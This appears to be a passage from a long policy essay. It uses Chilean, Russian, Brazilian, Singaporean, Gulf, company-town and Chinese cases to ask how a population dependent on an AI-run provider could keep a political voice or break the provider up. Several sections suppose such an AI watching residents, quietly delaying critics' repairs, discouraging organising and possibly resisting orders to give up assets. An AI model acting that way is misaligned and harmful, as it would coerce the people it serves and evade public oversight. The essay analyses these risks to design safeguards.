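In May 1958 Chile introduced a single official ballot paper. Baland and Robinson compared 246 municipalities at the parliamentary elections of 1957 and 1965. In 1957 the right-wing parties, which the landowners supported, did better where there were more inquilinos, workers who lived on the landowners' estates. Where the ratio of inquilinos to voters was 14 percentage points higher, the right's share of the vote was about 6 points higher. By 1965 this difference had disappeared. In Colchagua, a province of large estates, the right's share fell from 70.2% to 22.5%.

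Much else changed in those eight years. The Christian Democrats rose quickly, and many people voted for the first time. Nobody had recorded how many inquilinos were registered, so Baland and Robinson estimated the number in several ways. Their results are weaker when they allow each province its own trend. Still, Bellemare, in *Land and Politics*, quotes a later finding by Baland and Robinson that the reform reduced land prices by about 26% where this kind of tenancy was common, which suggests that buyers of estates had been paying partly for the votes that came with them.

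A secret ballot is less useful if people don't trust it. In a survey after Russia's presidential election of March 2012, 33% of workers thought their employer could find out how they had voted. *Political Machines at Work*, by Frye, Reuter and Szakonyi, examined the parliamentary election of December 2011 using a survey of 922 firms in 15 regional capitals and another of 1,600 citizens. About 24% of firms reported some political activity at work, though this could be as mild as lending a candidate a room. Among employed people, 25% said their employer had tried to influence whether they voted, and 11% said the same about which party they chose.

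People may not admit to a pollster that their job depends on voting, so Frye and colleagues also used a list experiment. They asked one random group how many of three harmless things, such as their own performance, would affect their job security, benefits or income in the coming year, without asking which ones. A second group got the same list plus their decision to vote. The average answers were 1.76 and 1.91, and the difference implies that about 15% of people thought their livelihood depended partly on voting.

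Russian firms often provide their workers with housing, clinics, child care and holidays. Frye and colleagues found that firms providing such benefits were more likely to mobilise their workers to vote, as were firms that depended on the state. In one case, a hospital's head doctor asked staff to take absentee ballots and vote in the hospital's own clinic. *Workplace Politics*, a later book by the same researchers, draws on surveys in eight countries and adds that politicians can more easily enlist employers whose workers are easy to replace.

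A secret ballot protects only the vote, and much of politics happens in public. Baland and Robinson point out that an employer can still punish union work, demonstrations and other visible activity. American employers also ask their workers to take part in politics. Hertel-Fernandez (2017), in *American Employers as Political Machines*, found that such requests around the 2014 election were about as effective as those from unions and parties, and most effective when employers warned of job losses.

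### Supply that politicians don't control

If people stay loyal because they fear losing supply, a supply that nobody can withdraw should free them. Bobonis, Gertler and colleagues (2022), in *Vulnerability and Clientelism*, tested something close to this in north-eastern Brazil, where droughts are common and many poor people ask local politicians for water, medicine or money, and the politicians expect support in return. The researchers worked with a charity that builds concrete cisterns, which each hold up to 16,000 litres of rainwater from the roof or water delivered by truck.

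The researchers found 1,308 rural households without piped water or a cistern, in 425 small neighbourhoods across 40 municipalities. They chose 189 of the neighbourhoods at random and offered every participating household there a free cistern. Local politicians had no say in who got one. The researchers then surveyed people after the municipal elections of October 2012 and again a year later.

In the comparison group, 17.7% of people had asked a politician for a private favour. Being offered a cistern reduced this share by 3 percentage points. Nearly all the reduction came from people who had talked with a local politician at least once a month before the campaign. Among them, the share fell by 10.9 points from 28.5%. The fall remained when the researchers left out requests for water, so people with a cistern seem to have asked for less of other things too. Dry weather made requests more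 common.

Bobonis and colleagues matched respondents to their voting machines to see whether the cisterns also changed votes. For every ten people in the cistern group, the sitting mayor got about one vote fewer and the challengers about one more. The researchers checked whether recipients had simply lowered their opinion of the mayor and found no sign of it, and politicians did not visit recipients less often. The vote estimates are rather imprecise, and many comparison households got cisterns from other programmes, which probably made the effects look smaller than they were. Another team reproduced the main results but questioned the finding about people in regular contact with politicians. In *Response to "A Comment on Vulnerability and Clientelism (2022)"*, Bobonis, Gertler and colleagues maintain that the finding holds under a stricter definition of such contact.

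The cisterns changed votes even though Brazil already had secret electronic voting. People who rely on a mayor's favours have their own reasons to want that mayor to win. In the year after the election, politicians in office granted favours to 3.9% of the comparison group, while those out of office granted them to 0.4%. Almost half of voters also showed their support publicly by wearing a candidate's sticker, painting a wall or joining a rally, and they did so more in places with less rain. Politicians could then neglect people who had publicly backed the loser.

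A secret ballot therefore can't protect people whose supply depends on who wins. A town might vote freely on whether to regulate its provider and still vote no, because people feared the provider would respond by cutting the food supply. The cisterns worked because the water stayed on the family's own land whoever won. But they met only one need, and an enterprise that also controlled homes and medical care would still have much more to withhold.

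### Rewarding a whole neighbourhood

Most Singaporeans live in flats built by the state's Housing and Development Board. In the 1990s the government began to renovate older estates and openly favoured those that supported the ruling People's Action Party. Goh (1996) defended this in *Speech by Prime Minister Goh Chok Tong at the Completion Ceremony*, given two days before a general election to residents of Boon Lay, whose precinct had just received balconies and barbecue pits. He told them, "The stronger your support, the further ahead you will be in the queue," though he said every constituency would be upgraded eventually.

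Goh argued that people who voted against the party while hoping to enjoy its budget surpluses were free riding, like workers who accept a union's pay deal without joining. He also thought good government would last only if people had an incentive to vote for it. Residents had to pay over $10,000 each for the main upgrading, and work went ahead only if more than 75% of a block's owners agreed. Goh did not think it was a threat to refuse to upgrade flats for people who had rejected the programme. Opposition voters' taxes had helped fund the surpluses, but he replied that those voters would still have to queue.

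The scheme didn't require anyone to see an individual ballot. Goh said that members of parliament would know which precincts supported them most. Smith and Bueno de Mesquita (2009), in *Pivotal Patronage*, explain why knowing precinct totals can be enough to influence voters. In their model, three precincts compete for a prize, and the party gives it to whichever produces the most votes. If everybody supports the party, each precinct has a one-in-three chance. If one voter defects, their precinct falls behind the other two and its chance drops to zero. If the prize is worth $9,000 to each resident, that vote costs the defector an expected $3,000, even though the party was certain to win.

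A dissenting vote also costs each neighbour $3,000, so they have a reason to discourage it. The pressure is much weaker in a real precinct, where some people always vote the other way and one ballot seldom decides the ranking. The model still shows how people might support a party whose policies they dislike, even when ballots stay secret.

The ruling party's vote share rose from 61% in 1991 to 65% in January 1997, but many other things were also at issue, so it is hard to know how many votes the policy won. Hougang and Potong Pasir elected opposition members anyway, and their lift upgrades began only in 2009, as Channel NewsAsia (2009) reported. The ruling party won Potong Pasir by 114 votes in 2011, after its long-serving opposition member had moved to another seat. Hougang has stayed with the opposition, according to Stomp's *WP retains strongholds in Aljunied and Hougang despite national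 swing to PAP* (2025), which describes upgrading opposition wards last as a former policy. Using data from 2010 to 2016, Diao, Sing and Zhang (2024) found in *The political economy of public housing upgrading programs* that upgrading in ruling-party constituencies still rose significantly in the quarter before a general election.

Hougang's voters risked going without a lift that stopped at every floor, but they kept their flats, jobs and schools. Few people would hold out for eighteen years if their food were at stake. Many Singaporeans also think the ruling party governs well. In a survey after the 2015 election, voters named the quality of parties and candidates more often than benefits or fear of the consequences, though frightened voters might not admit their fear to a pollster.

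### Gratitude and oil money

Good provision can win political support without any threat. Uruguay ran a cash programme for poor households from 2005 to 2007 and used a formula to decide who qualified. In *Government Transfers and Political Support* (2011), Marco Manacorda and colleagues compared households just above and just below the cut-off. Those that got the money were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to prefer the current government to the previous one. They may have been grateful, or they may have sensibly judged that this government helped people like them. Either is an ordinary part of democracy. Such support becomes a problem if people are so content that nobody is prepared when provision gets worse.

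Oil states have provided for their people on a much larger scale. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports were less democratic, even after allowing for income and region. Ross suggested that oil money lets governments tax people lightly and spend generously, which reduces demand for a say in government. Governments could also use the money to pay for more police and to stop independent groups from forming.

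Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), arguing that oil-rich countries might differ from others in ways unrelated to oil. Many Gulf states, for example, were autocratic before anyone drilled there. So they followed individual countries over time, some from as early as 1800, to test whether each became less democratic as it relied more on oil and minerals. They found no such effect, and in some tests they found the opposite. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that foreign companies had kept much of the oil income until the 1970s, when governments took control of it. When they analyzed the later years separately, oil again seemed to hold back democracy.

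Haber and Menaldo cast doubt on the claim that oil money turns every country into an autocracy. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that a government with a large income of its own can more easily avoid becoming democratic. That is another reason for recipients to secure a vote over their provider early.

Kuwait's merchants lost their political leverage when oil revenue meant the ruling family no longer needed their money. Before oil, the rulers relied on them for customs duties and loans, as the political scientist Jill Crystal describes in *Oil and Politics in the Gulf* (1990). In 1938 the merchants pressed the emir into accepting an elected council, which he dissolved within months. After oil revenue arrived, most of them withdrew from politics and grew rich on state contracts. They may have been content with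 this exchange, but they were no longer in a position to refuse it.

When oil prices collapsed after 2014, Gulf governments began to cut some of the benefits they had given their citizens. Saudi Arabia raised fuel prices and, in September 2016, cut state employees' allowances. In April 2017 activists used social media to call for protests. Security forces turned out, the protests did not happen, and the next day the king restored the allowances. That September the authorities arrested dozens of clerics, writers and academics, including an economist who had questioned the plan to sell shares in the state oil company. The government was evidently willing to spend money to avoid discontent, but it would not let people organise around their grievances.

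Kuwait had an elected parliament. When the government raised petrol prices by up to 80% in 2016, the dispute helped bring on an early election, in which opposition candidates won about half the seats. But Kuwaitis' political voice was insecure. In 2014 the government had stripped a former opposition member of parliament and the owner of an opposition newspaper of their citizenship, on which free health care, schooling and state jobs depend. In May 2024 the emir suspended parliament for up to four years.

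Foreign workers do most of the work in several Gulf states, but citizens still staff the ministries and much of the police, so rulers there need their citizens more than an AI-run enterprise would need the people it provides for.

### What an AI provider could notice

Landlords in Chile had to accompany their workers to the polls to control how they voted. Frye and colleagues note that mobilising employees takes time and lowers morale. An AI-run provider, by contrast, could use the locks it controls to see who visits whom, and could adjust each household's supply with almost no effort. A critic's broken heater could take nine days to mend instead of two, and the critic might never know whether the delay was deliberate.

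Such a provider could also guess how people vote, but the secret ballot would still protect the vote itself. Suppose the AI predicts from a woman's friends and complaints that she will oppose the provider, and punishes her for that. Because the AI can't see her actual vote, changing it wouldn't reduce the punishment. She would have a reason to see different friends and stop complaining, though, so the punishment would put pressure on what people do before an election to decide whom to vote for.

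A benevolent provider could weaken its critics' voice by helping them, even though it wouldn't punish them. If forty tenants in an ordinary block had the same boiler fault, they would grumble on the stairs, discover that they shared the problem and perhaps start a tenants' association. An AI that mended each boiler within an hour of the first complaint would leave them warmer but with no reason to meet. If it later made a decision they all disliked, they would have no association and little practice in running one. So AI would probably do most to strengthen contentment and isolation while the provider remained kind, and most to strengthen threats if the provider stopped being kind.

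| What weakens people's voice | Would a secret ballot block it? | Would unconditional supply block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to punish an individual's vote | Yes, if people trust it | Yes |
| Threat to punish visible activity | No | Yes |
| Rewards for loyal neighbourhoods | Only if counting hides where votes came from | Yes |
| Gratitude or contentment | No | It might reduce gratitude |
| Nowhere independent to organise | No | No |

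Unconditional supply here means that people get the same whatever they say, join or vote for, and that the provider can't change this by itself. It would have to cover extras as well as necessities, because in Singapore the pressure came from improvements to homes that were already adequate. A rule that repairs are done in the order people request them would protect the critic with the broken heater but might make a sick neighbour wait.

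An easier safeguard is to hide where votes came from. British officials mix papers from different ballot boxes before counting them, so nobody can tell how one street voted. This works only if the provider neither runs the count nor owns the machines, and no method of counting helps if nobody dares to stand for election. In Singapore's election of January 1997, the opposition contested fewer than half the seats.

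### Guaranteeing supply to some blocks

The Brazilian experiment suggests a way to test which mechanism matters most. An AI-run provider that served several hundred blocks could choose half of them at random and guarantee their supply under a fixed rule, enforced by an outside body. The other blocks would get equally good food and repairs, but at the provider's discretion. Half of each group would also get a hall and a message service that the provider didn't own, with messages it couldn't read. After a year or two, everyone would vote on a question that affected the provider, such as whether a regulator should set its terms. Officials would publish only the total for each of the four groups, since results for single blocks would let the provider reward or punish those blocks for their votes.

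If residents with guaranteed supply complained more openly and voted for the regulator more often, fear had been holding the others back, even if the provider had never threatened anyone. If only residents with a meeting hall did so, the others had lacked a place to organise. If all four groups voted alike, the most likely explanation would be contentment, but only if the trial had included a cut in supply that gave people a reason to object. A kind provider might be reluctant to make such a cut and could instead wait for a bad harvest, but it would then need to hold the vote while people were still unhappy about the smaller portions.

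## How company towns and similar systems were broken up

A lawsuit ended the Pullman company's ownership of the town of Pullman, whose residents never got to vote on the matter. Soon after the 1894 strike, Maurice Moloney, the attorney general of Illinois, asked a court to revoke the company's charter, the 1867 act by which the state legislature had created it. He argued that the company had no right to be a landlord, without claiming that it had mistreated its tenants.

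### What the charter allowed

Moloney used quo warranto, an old procedure in which the state asks by what authority someone is exercising a power. His complaint listed 25 items, including the houses, streets, churches, theatre, gasworks and a farm fertilized with the town's sewage. A lower court sided with the company on almost everything, and the state appealed.

On October 24, 1898, four of the seven Illinois Supreme Court justices ruled in *People ex rel. Moloney v. Pullman's Palace-Car Co* that the company had to give up the town. They applied the rule that a corporation has only the powers its charter grants, plus any others it needs to use them. Those additional powers had to serve the granted ones directly. Pullman's charter let it make, buy, sell and run railway cars, and own whatever land was "necessary for the successful prosecution of their business".

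The company argued that its houses passed this test. When it bought the site in about 1880, at most 25 houses stood within two miles, all occupied, and skilled men would not come without homes for their families. It said it had built 2,200 dwellings for that reason and made no real profit on them. The state argued only about the law, so the court had to take these facts as true.

The court still rejected the conclusion. The site was on a railway line a few miles from Chicago, and the majority saw no reason to doubt that builders, grocers and butchers would have come once they heard about the factory. In its view, the state would have provided schools. The court observed that workers also need bread, medicine and dentists, but that a maker of railway cars doesn't gain the power to supply these things just because its workers need them. The majority was guessing what other people would have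 done, and the guess was hard to check because the company had built the town before others had the chance. It was probably a good guess, since private houses and shops multiplied in the neighbouring settlements of Roseland and Kensington.

Other courts had allowed mining and lumber companies to house their workers, and the Illinois court did not dispute those decisions. A mine has to be where the coal is, and there may be nobody else nearby to build houses. The exception makes sense as a rule about what a business needs, but it is nearly backwards as protection for residents. It let the state break up a town whose residents could walk to another landlord, and left alone the remote camps whose residents couldn't.

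The court accepted that the company's motives may have been partly benevolent. But it held that a town whose streets, schools, shops and homes all belonged to one corporation was "incompatible with the theory and spirit of our institutions". It said that public authorities should control streets and schools, and that trade, not one owner, should determine how many people sell necessities. The justices also worried that because a corporation never dies, its land would never pass to heirs who might sell it. These objections would have applied even if every tenant had liked the landlord. In that respect the ruling resembles Pettit's view of domination, though the justices seem to have cared at least as much about competition and the land market as about freedom.

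The company also pointed out that the state had known about the town for more than a decade, had taxed it, and had sent a committee of legislators to inspect it in 1891. The court answered that a state doesn't lose its right to object by delaying. But it let the company keep an office block in central Chicago, even though the company rented out more than half of it, and continue selling spare steam to the factory next door. The vote was four to three, with Justices Craig, Wilkin and Cartwright dissenting.

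The ruling would be of little use against an AI-run provider today. American states now generally let a company incorporate for any lawful purpose, so its founders could include providing food, housing and medicine among its purposes from the start. An attorney general would need another legal ground, such as competition law, or a new statute.

### Who bought the town

The company took nine years to start selling the houses. Its deadline was 1904, according to the Newberry Library's *Financial Records*, but it negotiated a five-year extension and began selling in 1907. Residents got the first option to buy, at low prices, with small down payments and long mortgages. According to a 1915 account cited by the National Park Service, a house cost 100 times its monthly rent, payable in instalments hardly larger than the rent had been.

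Many tenants accepted the offer to buy. The company's records include a ledger of buyers' mortgage payments from 1909 to 1919, so some of them apparently still owed it money every month. But a mortgage was much safer than one of the company's old leases, and buyers who kept up their payments could now strike without worrying that their employer would evict them.

Some of the town stayed with the family and company of George Pullman, who had died in 1897. His widow bought the Arcade, the main shopping building. His daughter bought some of the tenements and kept the same rent collector, so her tenants may hardly have noticed the breakup. The poorest residents gained the least. The Pullman Land Association, the company's property arm, kept many of the smallest houses in the north of the town. According to the National Park Service, by 1915 two families often shared a northern house meant for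 one. Each family paid $6.50 a month, so the landlord collected $13 for a house that a single family would have rented for $8.

Other residents took the sale as a chance to leave. Some had been leaving for years, often to own a home or live near people who spoke their language, and after 1907 many more moved to Roseland and West Pullman. Immigrants from southern and eastern Europe replaced them. The company was switching from wooden cars to steel ones, which took less skill to build, and it paid the newcomers less. Three or four families often shared one house, according to the Newberry Library's *John McLean* (2021). Still, federal surveyors found in 1939 that every home was occupied, half of them by their owners.

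Services caused less trouble than one might expect, because Chicago had annexed the area in 1889, against the wishes of most people in the town. By the time of the ruling, the city already ran the schools in rented buildings. The shopkeepers could keep their businesses but needed a new landlord. Upkeep, however, declined. The National Park Service's *Cultural Landscape Report* (2026) says that the city struggled to pay for roads and sewers, the landscaped park became a plain field, and the Arcade fell into such disrepair that its owners demolished it in 1927. The company had kept the town attractive partly to advertise itself, and nobody else had that reason to maintain it.

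Residents also began to organise. In 1908 a homeowners' association, led largely by women, petitioned for better trains, safer crossings and repairs to the pavements. It got some streets resurfaced before folding after a few years. Another association was founded in 1928 to keep Black people out, and its members pledged not to sell or rent to them before 1950. The company had kept the town white by renting new homes only to factory employees and hiring no Black workers in the factory. After the breakup, several hundred owners could continue that exclusion by agreeing among themselves.

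### When coal companies sold their houses

Most of the coal companies got out of housing between the 1920s and the 1960s because it was no longer profitable, and no court forced any coal company to sell.

Cars removed much of the reason for coal company towns. A miner with a car and a paved road could live in an ordinary town, drive to the pit, and shop wherever prices were lowest. From 1933, the federal code for the coal industry and the union's contracts also barred companies from requiring miners to live in company houses or shop at company stores. The power to evict strikers became less useful once strikes usually ended in a contract. Companies were left with many ageing wooden houses that needed paint, roofs and water pipes.

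Soft-coal employment then fell by more than half, from about 416,000 workers in 1950 to 169,000 in 1960, according to the U.S. Bureau of Mines. Output also fell, from 516 million tons to 416 million, but if output per miner had stayed at its 1950 level, that drop would have eliminated only about 81,000 jobs. Most of the other 165,000 or so disappeared because machines let each miner dig more coal. The union had accepted the machines in return for higher wages and a welfare fund.

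Prices for the houses could be very low. At Cokedale, Colorado, the owner closed the mine in 1947 and offered residents their homes for $100 a room and $50 for the lot, so a four-room house cost $450. That was generous for anyone who had a pension or could find work in the next town, and Cokedale still exists. Owners of most other coal camps in the area had dismantled them after the First World War. But buying a cheap house can also leave a family stuck in a place without work. Harry Caudill, a Kentucky lawyer, described in *Night Comes to the Cumberlands* (1963) how miners in the eastern part of the state bought their camp houses from the companies and then lost their jobs. They no longer had a landlord who could evict them, but nobody wanted to buy a house beside a closed mine. The population of McDowell County, West Virginia, fell from almost 99,000 in 1950 to about 51,000 in 1970.

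In 1956 the miners' welfare fund opened ten hospitals in Kentucky, Virginia and West Virginia, which freed families from the company doctor. But the fund was financed by a payment of 40 cents for every ton of coal, so the families' health care still depended on the company's sales. By 1962 the fund could no longer afford the hospitals, and their future was uncertain for a few months until a non-profit organisation with church backing and public money took over all ten.

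### China's work units

The Chinese state ended a far larger system. Under Mao, a city dweller's work unit, or danwei, provided a job, a home, health care, food rations and schooling. Third Bit's *Big Tech is Like a Danwei* points out that anyone the unit expelled lost all of these at once. The government owned most of the units, so it could change the arrangement by decree, and it did so one service at a time through the 1990s. The order of these changes makes this the most useful of the four cases.

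Food rationing ended first, and the change went smoothly. Farmers had been selling in city markets since the early 1980s, so by the time the government abolished grain coupons in 1993, most people could already buy what they wanted without them.

Housing took longer. Units sold flats to their tenants at well below market value, and in 1998 the central government told them to stop handing out new ones. By the mid-2000s roughly four in five urban households owned their homes. Shing-Yi Wang's *Credit Constraints, Job Mobility, and Entrepreneurship* (2012) found that the sales led more people to start businesses. Owners could draw on the value of the flat, and they could leave a state job without moving out. This is good evidence that separating the home from the job gave people a real choice. The gains were uneven, because a worker in a failing factory might get two damp rooms or nothing, while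 a senior official in a rich unit bought a large flat at a discount.

For jobs and health care, China let the old system lapse before the new one was working. By the government's count, state enterprises laid off about 28 million people between 1998 and 2003. Many also lost their medical cover, or kept it in name only because their factory could not pay the bills. In the national health surveys, the share of urban residents without insurance rose from 27% in 1993 to 44% in 1998. A new insurance scheme for urban employees began at the end of 1998, but the government did not start one for children, the unemployed and others without a formal job until 2007.

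The people harmed by this were mostly middle-aged workers in the industrial north-east, who had accepted low wages for decades because they believed the unit would look after them. They had little left to bargain with. In March 2002 tens of thousands marched in the city of Liaoyang over unpaid wages and pensions. Officials paid some of what the workers were owed, and a court sent two of the organisers to prison.

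### The town that wanted its factory back

Pikalyovo, a Russian town of about 22,000 people east of St Petersburg, grew up around a single Soviet complex that made alumina, cement and chemicals from the same ore. Each plant used what another left over. Privatisation gave the three plants separate owners, who could not agree on what to charge one another in the slump of 2008. One plant stopped, which left the others without materials, and by early 2009 most of the complex's 4,500 or so workers were idle.

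By then most Russians could own their flats, because a 1991 law let tenants take ownership for free. But the alumina plant's power station supplied Pikalyovo's heat and hot water. The station fell behind on its gas bill, and in May the hot water went off across the town. Residents burst into a meeting at the mayor's office. On June 2 several hundred of them blocked the main road, and traffic reportedly backed up for hundreds of kilometres.

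Two days later the prime minister, Vladimir Putin, arrived with television crews, scolded the owners and made the billionaire Oleg Deripaska sign a supply contract on camera. Workers got more than 41 million roubles in back pay, about $1.3 million at the time, and the plants gradually restarted.

The protesters won even though the plants were already idle and they had no labour to withhold. They frightened the government, which had the power to intimidate the owners. Russia officially had more than 300 such single-industry towns, and officials could imagine the same thing happening in all of them. The political scientist Stephen Crowley has argued that this fear led the state to keep unprofitable plants open when it might have helped people to leave. So the protest restored the supply, but the town still depended on the same source for its heat and wages.

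### Leaving faster than anyone can replace you

Taken together, the four endings differ most in who was ready to step in.

| System | Who could end it | Were other suppliers ready? | Who bore most of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pullman | The state, through its courts | Yes, Chicago was next door | Tenants in the smallest houses |
| Coal towns | The companies | For shopping, yes; for jobs, mostly not | Miners who had bought, and families who moved |
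| Danwei | The central government | For food, yes; for health care, not for years | Laid-off workers |
| Pikalyovo | Any one of three owners | No | The residents, until the state stepped in |

A breakup frees people if they can go on living roughly as before while the old provider loses its power over them. A provider that simply leaves has abandoned them, even if it gives them the deeds to their houses. Freeing and abandonment can happen in the same town, as when a Chinese factory sold a worker her flat and stopped paying for her medicine.

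Timing accounts for a good deal of the difference, and simple arithmetic shows how much. Suppose a provider winds down its supply at a steady rate over *N* years, while others build theirs up at a steady rate over *M* years. If *M* is longer than *N*, the total shortfall is

(*M* − *N*)/2 years of full supply

If a provider withdraws over one year but farms and clinics need four years to replace it, people go without the equivalent of eighteen months' food and medicine. If the provider takes four years to withdraw, there is no shortage. By this measure, the Pullman company's delay was less harmful than it looks, since nine years was ample time for a suburb of Chicago to find other landlords. However, the formula treats a shortage of paint the same as a shortage of food, and even a fortnight without food can kill people. Replacement food supplies therefore have to be ready before the provider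 leaves.

A good design can make *M* very short. When gas prices soared in 2021 and 2022, 29 British energy suppliers serving about four million households failed. Hardly anyone lost power, because the failed firms did not own the wires or pipes, and the regulator could move their customers to another firm or keep a large supplier running under an administrator. The National Audit Office put the cost at about £2.7 billion, or £94 for each household in the country. That spread the loss widely instead of leaving a few thousand people in one town with nothing.

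### If the provider runs on AI

Neither the justices who broke up Pullman nor the attorney general rented from the company. Putin could bully Deripaska because Moscow didn't depend on him for hot water. An AI-run enterprise that supplied one city would be in much the same position as Pullman, because the rest of the country could check it. If it supplied the whole country, the courts' own staff would depend on it for food, and judges would probably be reluctant to break it up if they expected a famine to follow.

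Even a benevolent provider could make a breakup harder by truthfully telling the court that it would leave thousands of people worse off for several years. The Illinois court could dismiss the claim that workers had needed the company's houses, because anyone could see builders at work in Roseland. A court deciding whether to break up an AI-run food system might have only the provider's forecast of what would happen.

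There may also be nobody to take over from the AI. Tenants who bought houses in Pullman needed no new skills to live in them. Pikalyovo's plants could restart because the people who ran them were still in town and wanted their jobs back. If AI had run the kitchens, warehouses and clinic for twenty years, there would be no experienced workers to bring back, and the buildings might not suit people. A warehouse built for robots can do without lights, aisles or labels that a person could read.

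However, software can change hands faster than any workforce. A court could transfer the farms, the kitchens and a copy of the AI to a new owner on Friday evening, and residents could still get breakfast as usual on Saturday. No coal company or Chinese factory could have changed hands so smoothly. If the owners were the problem, such a transfer might be easier than any earlier breakup. It would do little good if the AI were the problem, because the same AI would still decide who deserved a bigger flat.

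Dividing the enterprise into competing parts would be harder than handing it over whole. Pikalyovo's plants had three owners but did not compete, because Soviet engineers had designed them to work as one. An AI that planned a town's farms, heating and clinic together would probably save money through similar integration, such as using the waste heat from one to warm another. Each saving of this kind would make the enterprise harder to divide. A regulator who wanted to keep breakup possible would have to require some duplication, such as a second boiler or kitchens that could buy from any farm.

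### A month without the provider

While such an arrangement was still working well, people could test whether it could be undone. An outside authority could choose one district by lot and take over its food, repairs and medical care for a month, using human workers, other suppliers and no software from the provider. The provider would stand by in case anyone was in danger. Observers would count late meals, cold flats and untreated patients, and add up the cost. A low-risk service such as laundry would be a sensible place to start.

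If the district managed, the authority would have a team that knew how to do it, which is worth having whatever the result. If it managed only with a copy of the provider's AI, residents could expect to remain dependent on the model under a new owner. If it failed in the first week but was coping by the fourth, the authority would have a rough idea of how much notice a real breakup needed. The authority would have to repeat the test every few years to keep its team in practice.

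One district is an easier case than a country because its neighbours would still have full kitchens and could send food. The trial would also be weak evidence of whether the provider would obey an order it disliked, because it had agreed to this one. To test that, the authority would have to demand something the provider wanted to keep, such as a profitable farm or the records of who had complained, and see whether the provider handed it over.

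## Whether ownership or legal rights can replace bargaining power

An authority that can make a provider hand over a profitable farm must have some legal claim to the farm. Many people who worry about dependence would start by giving recipients a legal right to what they receive, so that they depend less on the provider's kindness. The right could be to an income, shares in the enterprise, the proceeds of a tax, or control of the land and power stations the enterprise runs on. These rights differ a good deal in what they would leave a recipient if the provider turned hostile.

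### An income large enough to refuse with

In *Independence, Propertylessness, and Basic Income* (2013), the philosopher Karl Widerquist argues that people without property have to work for people who have it, because other people's property rights stop them from farming or building for themselves. He defines freedom as "the power to say no", meaning the ability to refuse to serve anyone else and still live decently, so he considers people without property unfree even if their employers are kind. To give them this power, he proposes an unconditional income that covers basic needs. He regards it as compensation that owners owe for the resources they have closed off, not as charity.

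The independent income would give recipients a better alternative to the provider, but no bargaining power over a provider that needs no workers. In the earlier bargaining example, a recipient who left would have 20. If the income added 40, that person could leave with 60, so the provider couldn't hold them below that amount. This is less than the 90 a worker could bargain for, but it doesn't depend on anybody needing the recipient.

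The income protects recipients only if it comes from someone other than the provider and they can spend it elsewhere. A provider that owned the only shop could raise prices until the income bought very little, or refuse to serve critics. Widerquist's argument starts with people who have lost access to land, and under total provision, restoring that access might protect them better than giving them money.

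### Owning half of the AI companies

In April 2026 OpenAI published a paper proposing taxes on automated labour, trials of a 32-hour week and a public wealth fund to which AI companies would contribute (The Next Web, 2026). OpenAI's announcement, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and offers grants to people who want to develop them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has reportedly gone further and suggested giving the US government 5% of the company (Blueprint for Free Speech, *How public good can trump private profit*). Anthropic has proposed "national sovereign wealth funds with stakes in A.I." (quoted by Senator Bernie Sanders's office in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*).

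Sanders's own bill is much more ambitious. It would move half the stock of the big AI companies into a public fund, and companies with other lines of business would have to split off their AI operations. The fund would also have some influence over how the companies were run, according to Business Report's *Bernie Sanders proposes national AI wealth fund*. *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a survey in which 69% supported a stock transfer of this size. In Britain, the MP Liam Byrne has called for a National AI Dividend Fund (Byrne (2026), *A Piece of the Machine*). *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) defends government stakes in companies partly for their "civic dividends".

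The cash dividends would be small at first. Senator Bernie Sanders's office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, expects a 5% annual payout to give everyone in America more than $1,000. Divided among about 340 million people, 5% of $7 trillion is roughly $1,030 each per year. Paying everyone $1,000 a month would take a fund of about $82 trillion, almost twelve times as much. The bill's supporters expect AI companies to grow quickly, and they may, but the first dividends would give hardly anyone the power to say no.

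It is also unclear how the government would earn an income from companies that are growing fast and need cash (Fortune, 2026). If they paid no dividends, the fund might have to sell 5% of its remaining shares every year to pay citizens. Its holding in each company would then fall from 50% to 25% in about thirteen and a half years, whatever happened to the share price, and the public would lose votes as the shares were sold.

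If a provider turned hostile, those votes would matter more than the dividends, because shareholders can replace directors but usually can't force a company to pay out its profits. Citizens would influence the votes only indirectly, by electing a government that would choose the fund's managers. The managers would vote on the directors, who would instruct the AI. Owning half the shares may also not give the fund control if the founders keep shares with extra votes. If recipients owned the shares directly, they could vote on the directors themselves, but those who were short of money might sell their shares unless the law stopped them.

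### A tax on tokens

Governments raise much of their money from wages, and AI could shrink that source. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, borrow a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that taxes on labour can raise as a share of national income:

(1 − *α*) / (1 + *ε*(1 − *α*))

Here *α* is the share of income that goes to capital, and *ε* measures how strongly taxable wages shrink in response to tax. If *ε* is 0.5, the maximum is about 46% of national income when capital's share is 40%, and under 10% when it is 90%.

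Irwin and colleagues want researchers to work on a replacement, which they call a token tax. Tokens are the small pieces of text that language models read and write, and developers usually charge by the token. The tax would be a percentage of the bill, so at 10% a developer would owe ten cents on every dollar. It would be due in the customer's country, which would help countries without their own AI companies. It would apply only to sales to final consumers, not to businesses that buy AI to make something else.

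Developers would have a reason to report too few tokens. Irwin and colleagues would require cloud companies, which rent out the computers, to check the count from outside. If that failed, the developer would owe a standard amount for its type of model, and as a last resort auditors would examine how the model produced its output. Irwin and colleagues accept that the first two methods don't work reliably yet. They also have no ready solution for companies that run their own models on their own computers, though they suggest an international register of advanced chips. The United States or China might also block the tax, as Washington tried to do with European digital services taxes by threatening tariffs.

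A total provider might owe almost nothing under this design, because it would supply meals and heating without billing anyone for tokens. If it bought its AI from a developer, the purchase would be exempt as a business expense. If it ran its own model, there would be no bill to tax. A tax on its land would be harder to avoid, since it couldn't move or hide the land.

Even a tax that worked would give the money to the state, which would decide how much to pass on. Like Holmes, and like Drago and Laine, Irwin and colleagues fear that a state living on AI revenue will lose interest in its people, and they want the tax in place before that happens. But the money from a token tax would itself be AI revenue. An early law could require that it go to citizens, but a later government that no longer needed those citizens could change the law.

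### Holding the power station

Holmes thinks taxes should come with democratic control of the infrastructure that AI depends on. He distrusts a stipend paid from wealth that people "neither own nor govern". A stipend funded by a token tax fits that description, and arguably so does one from a distant public fund.

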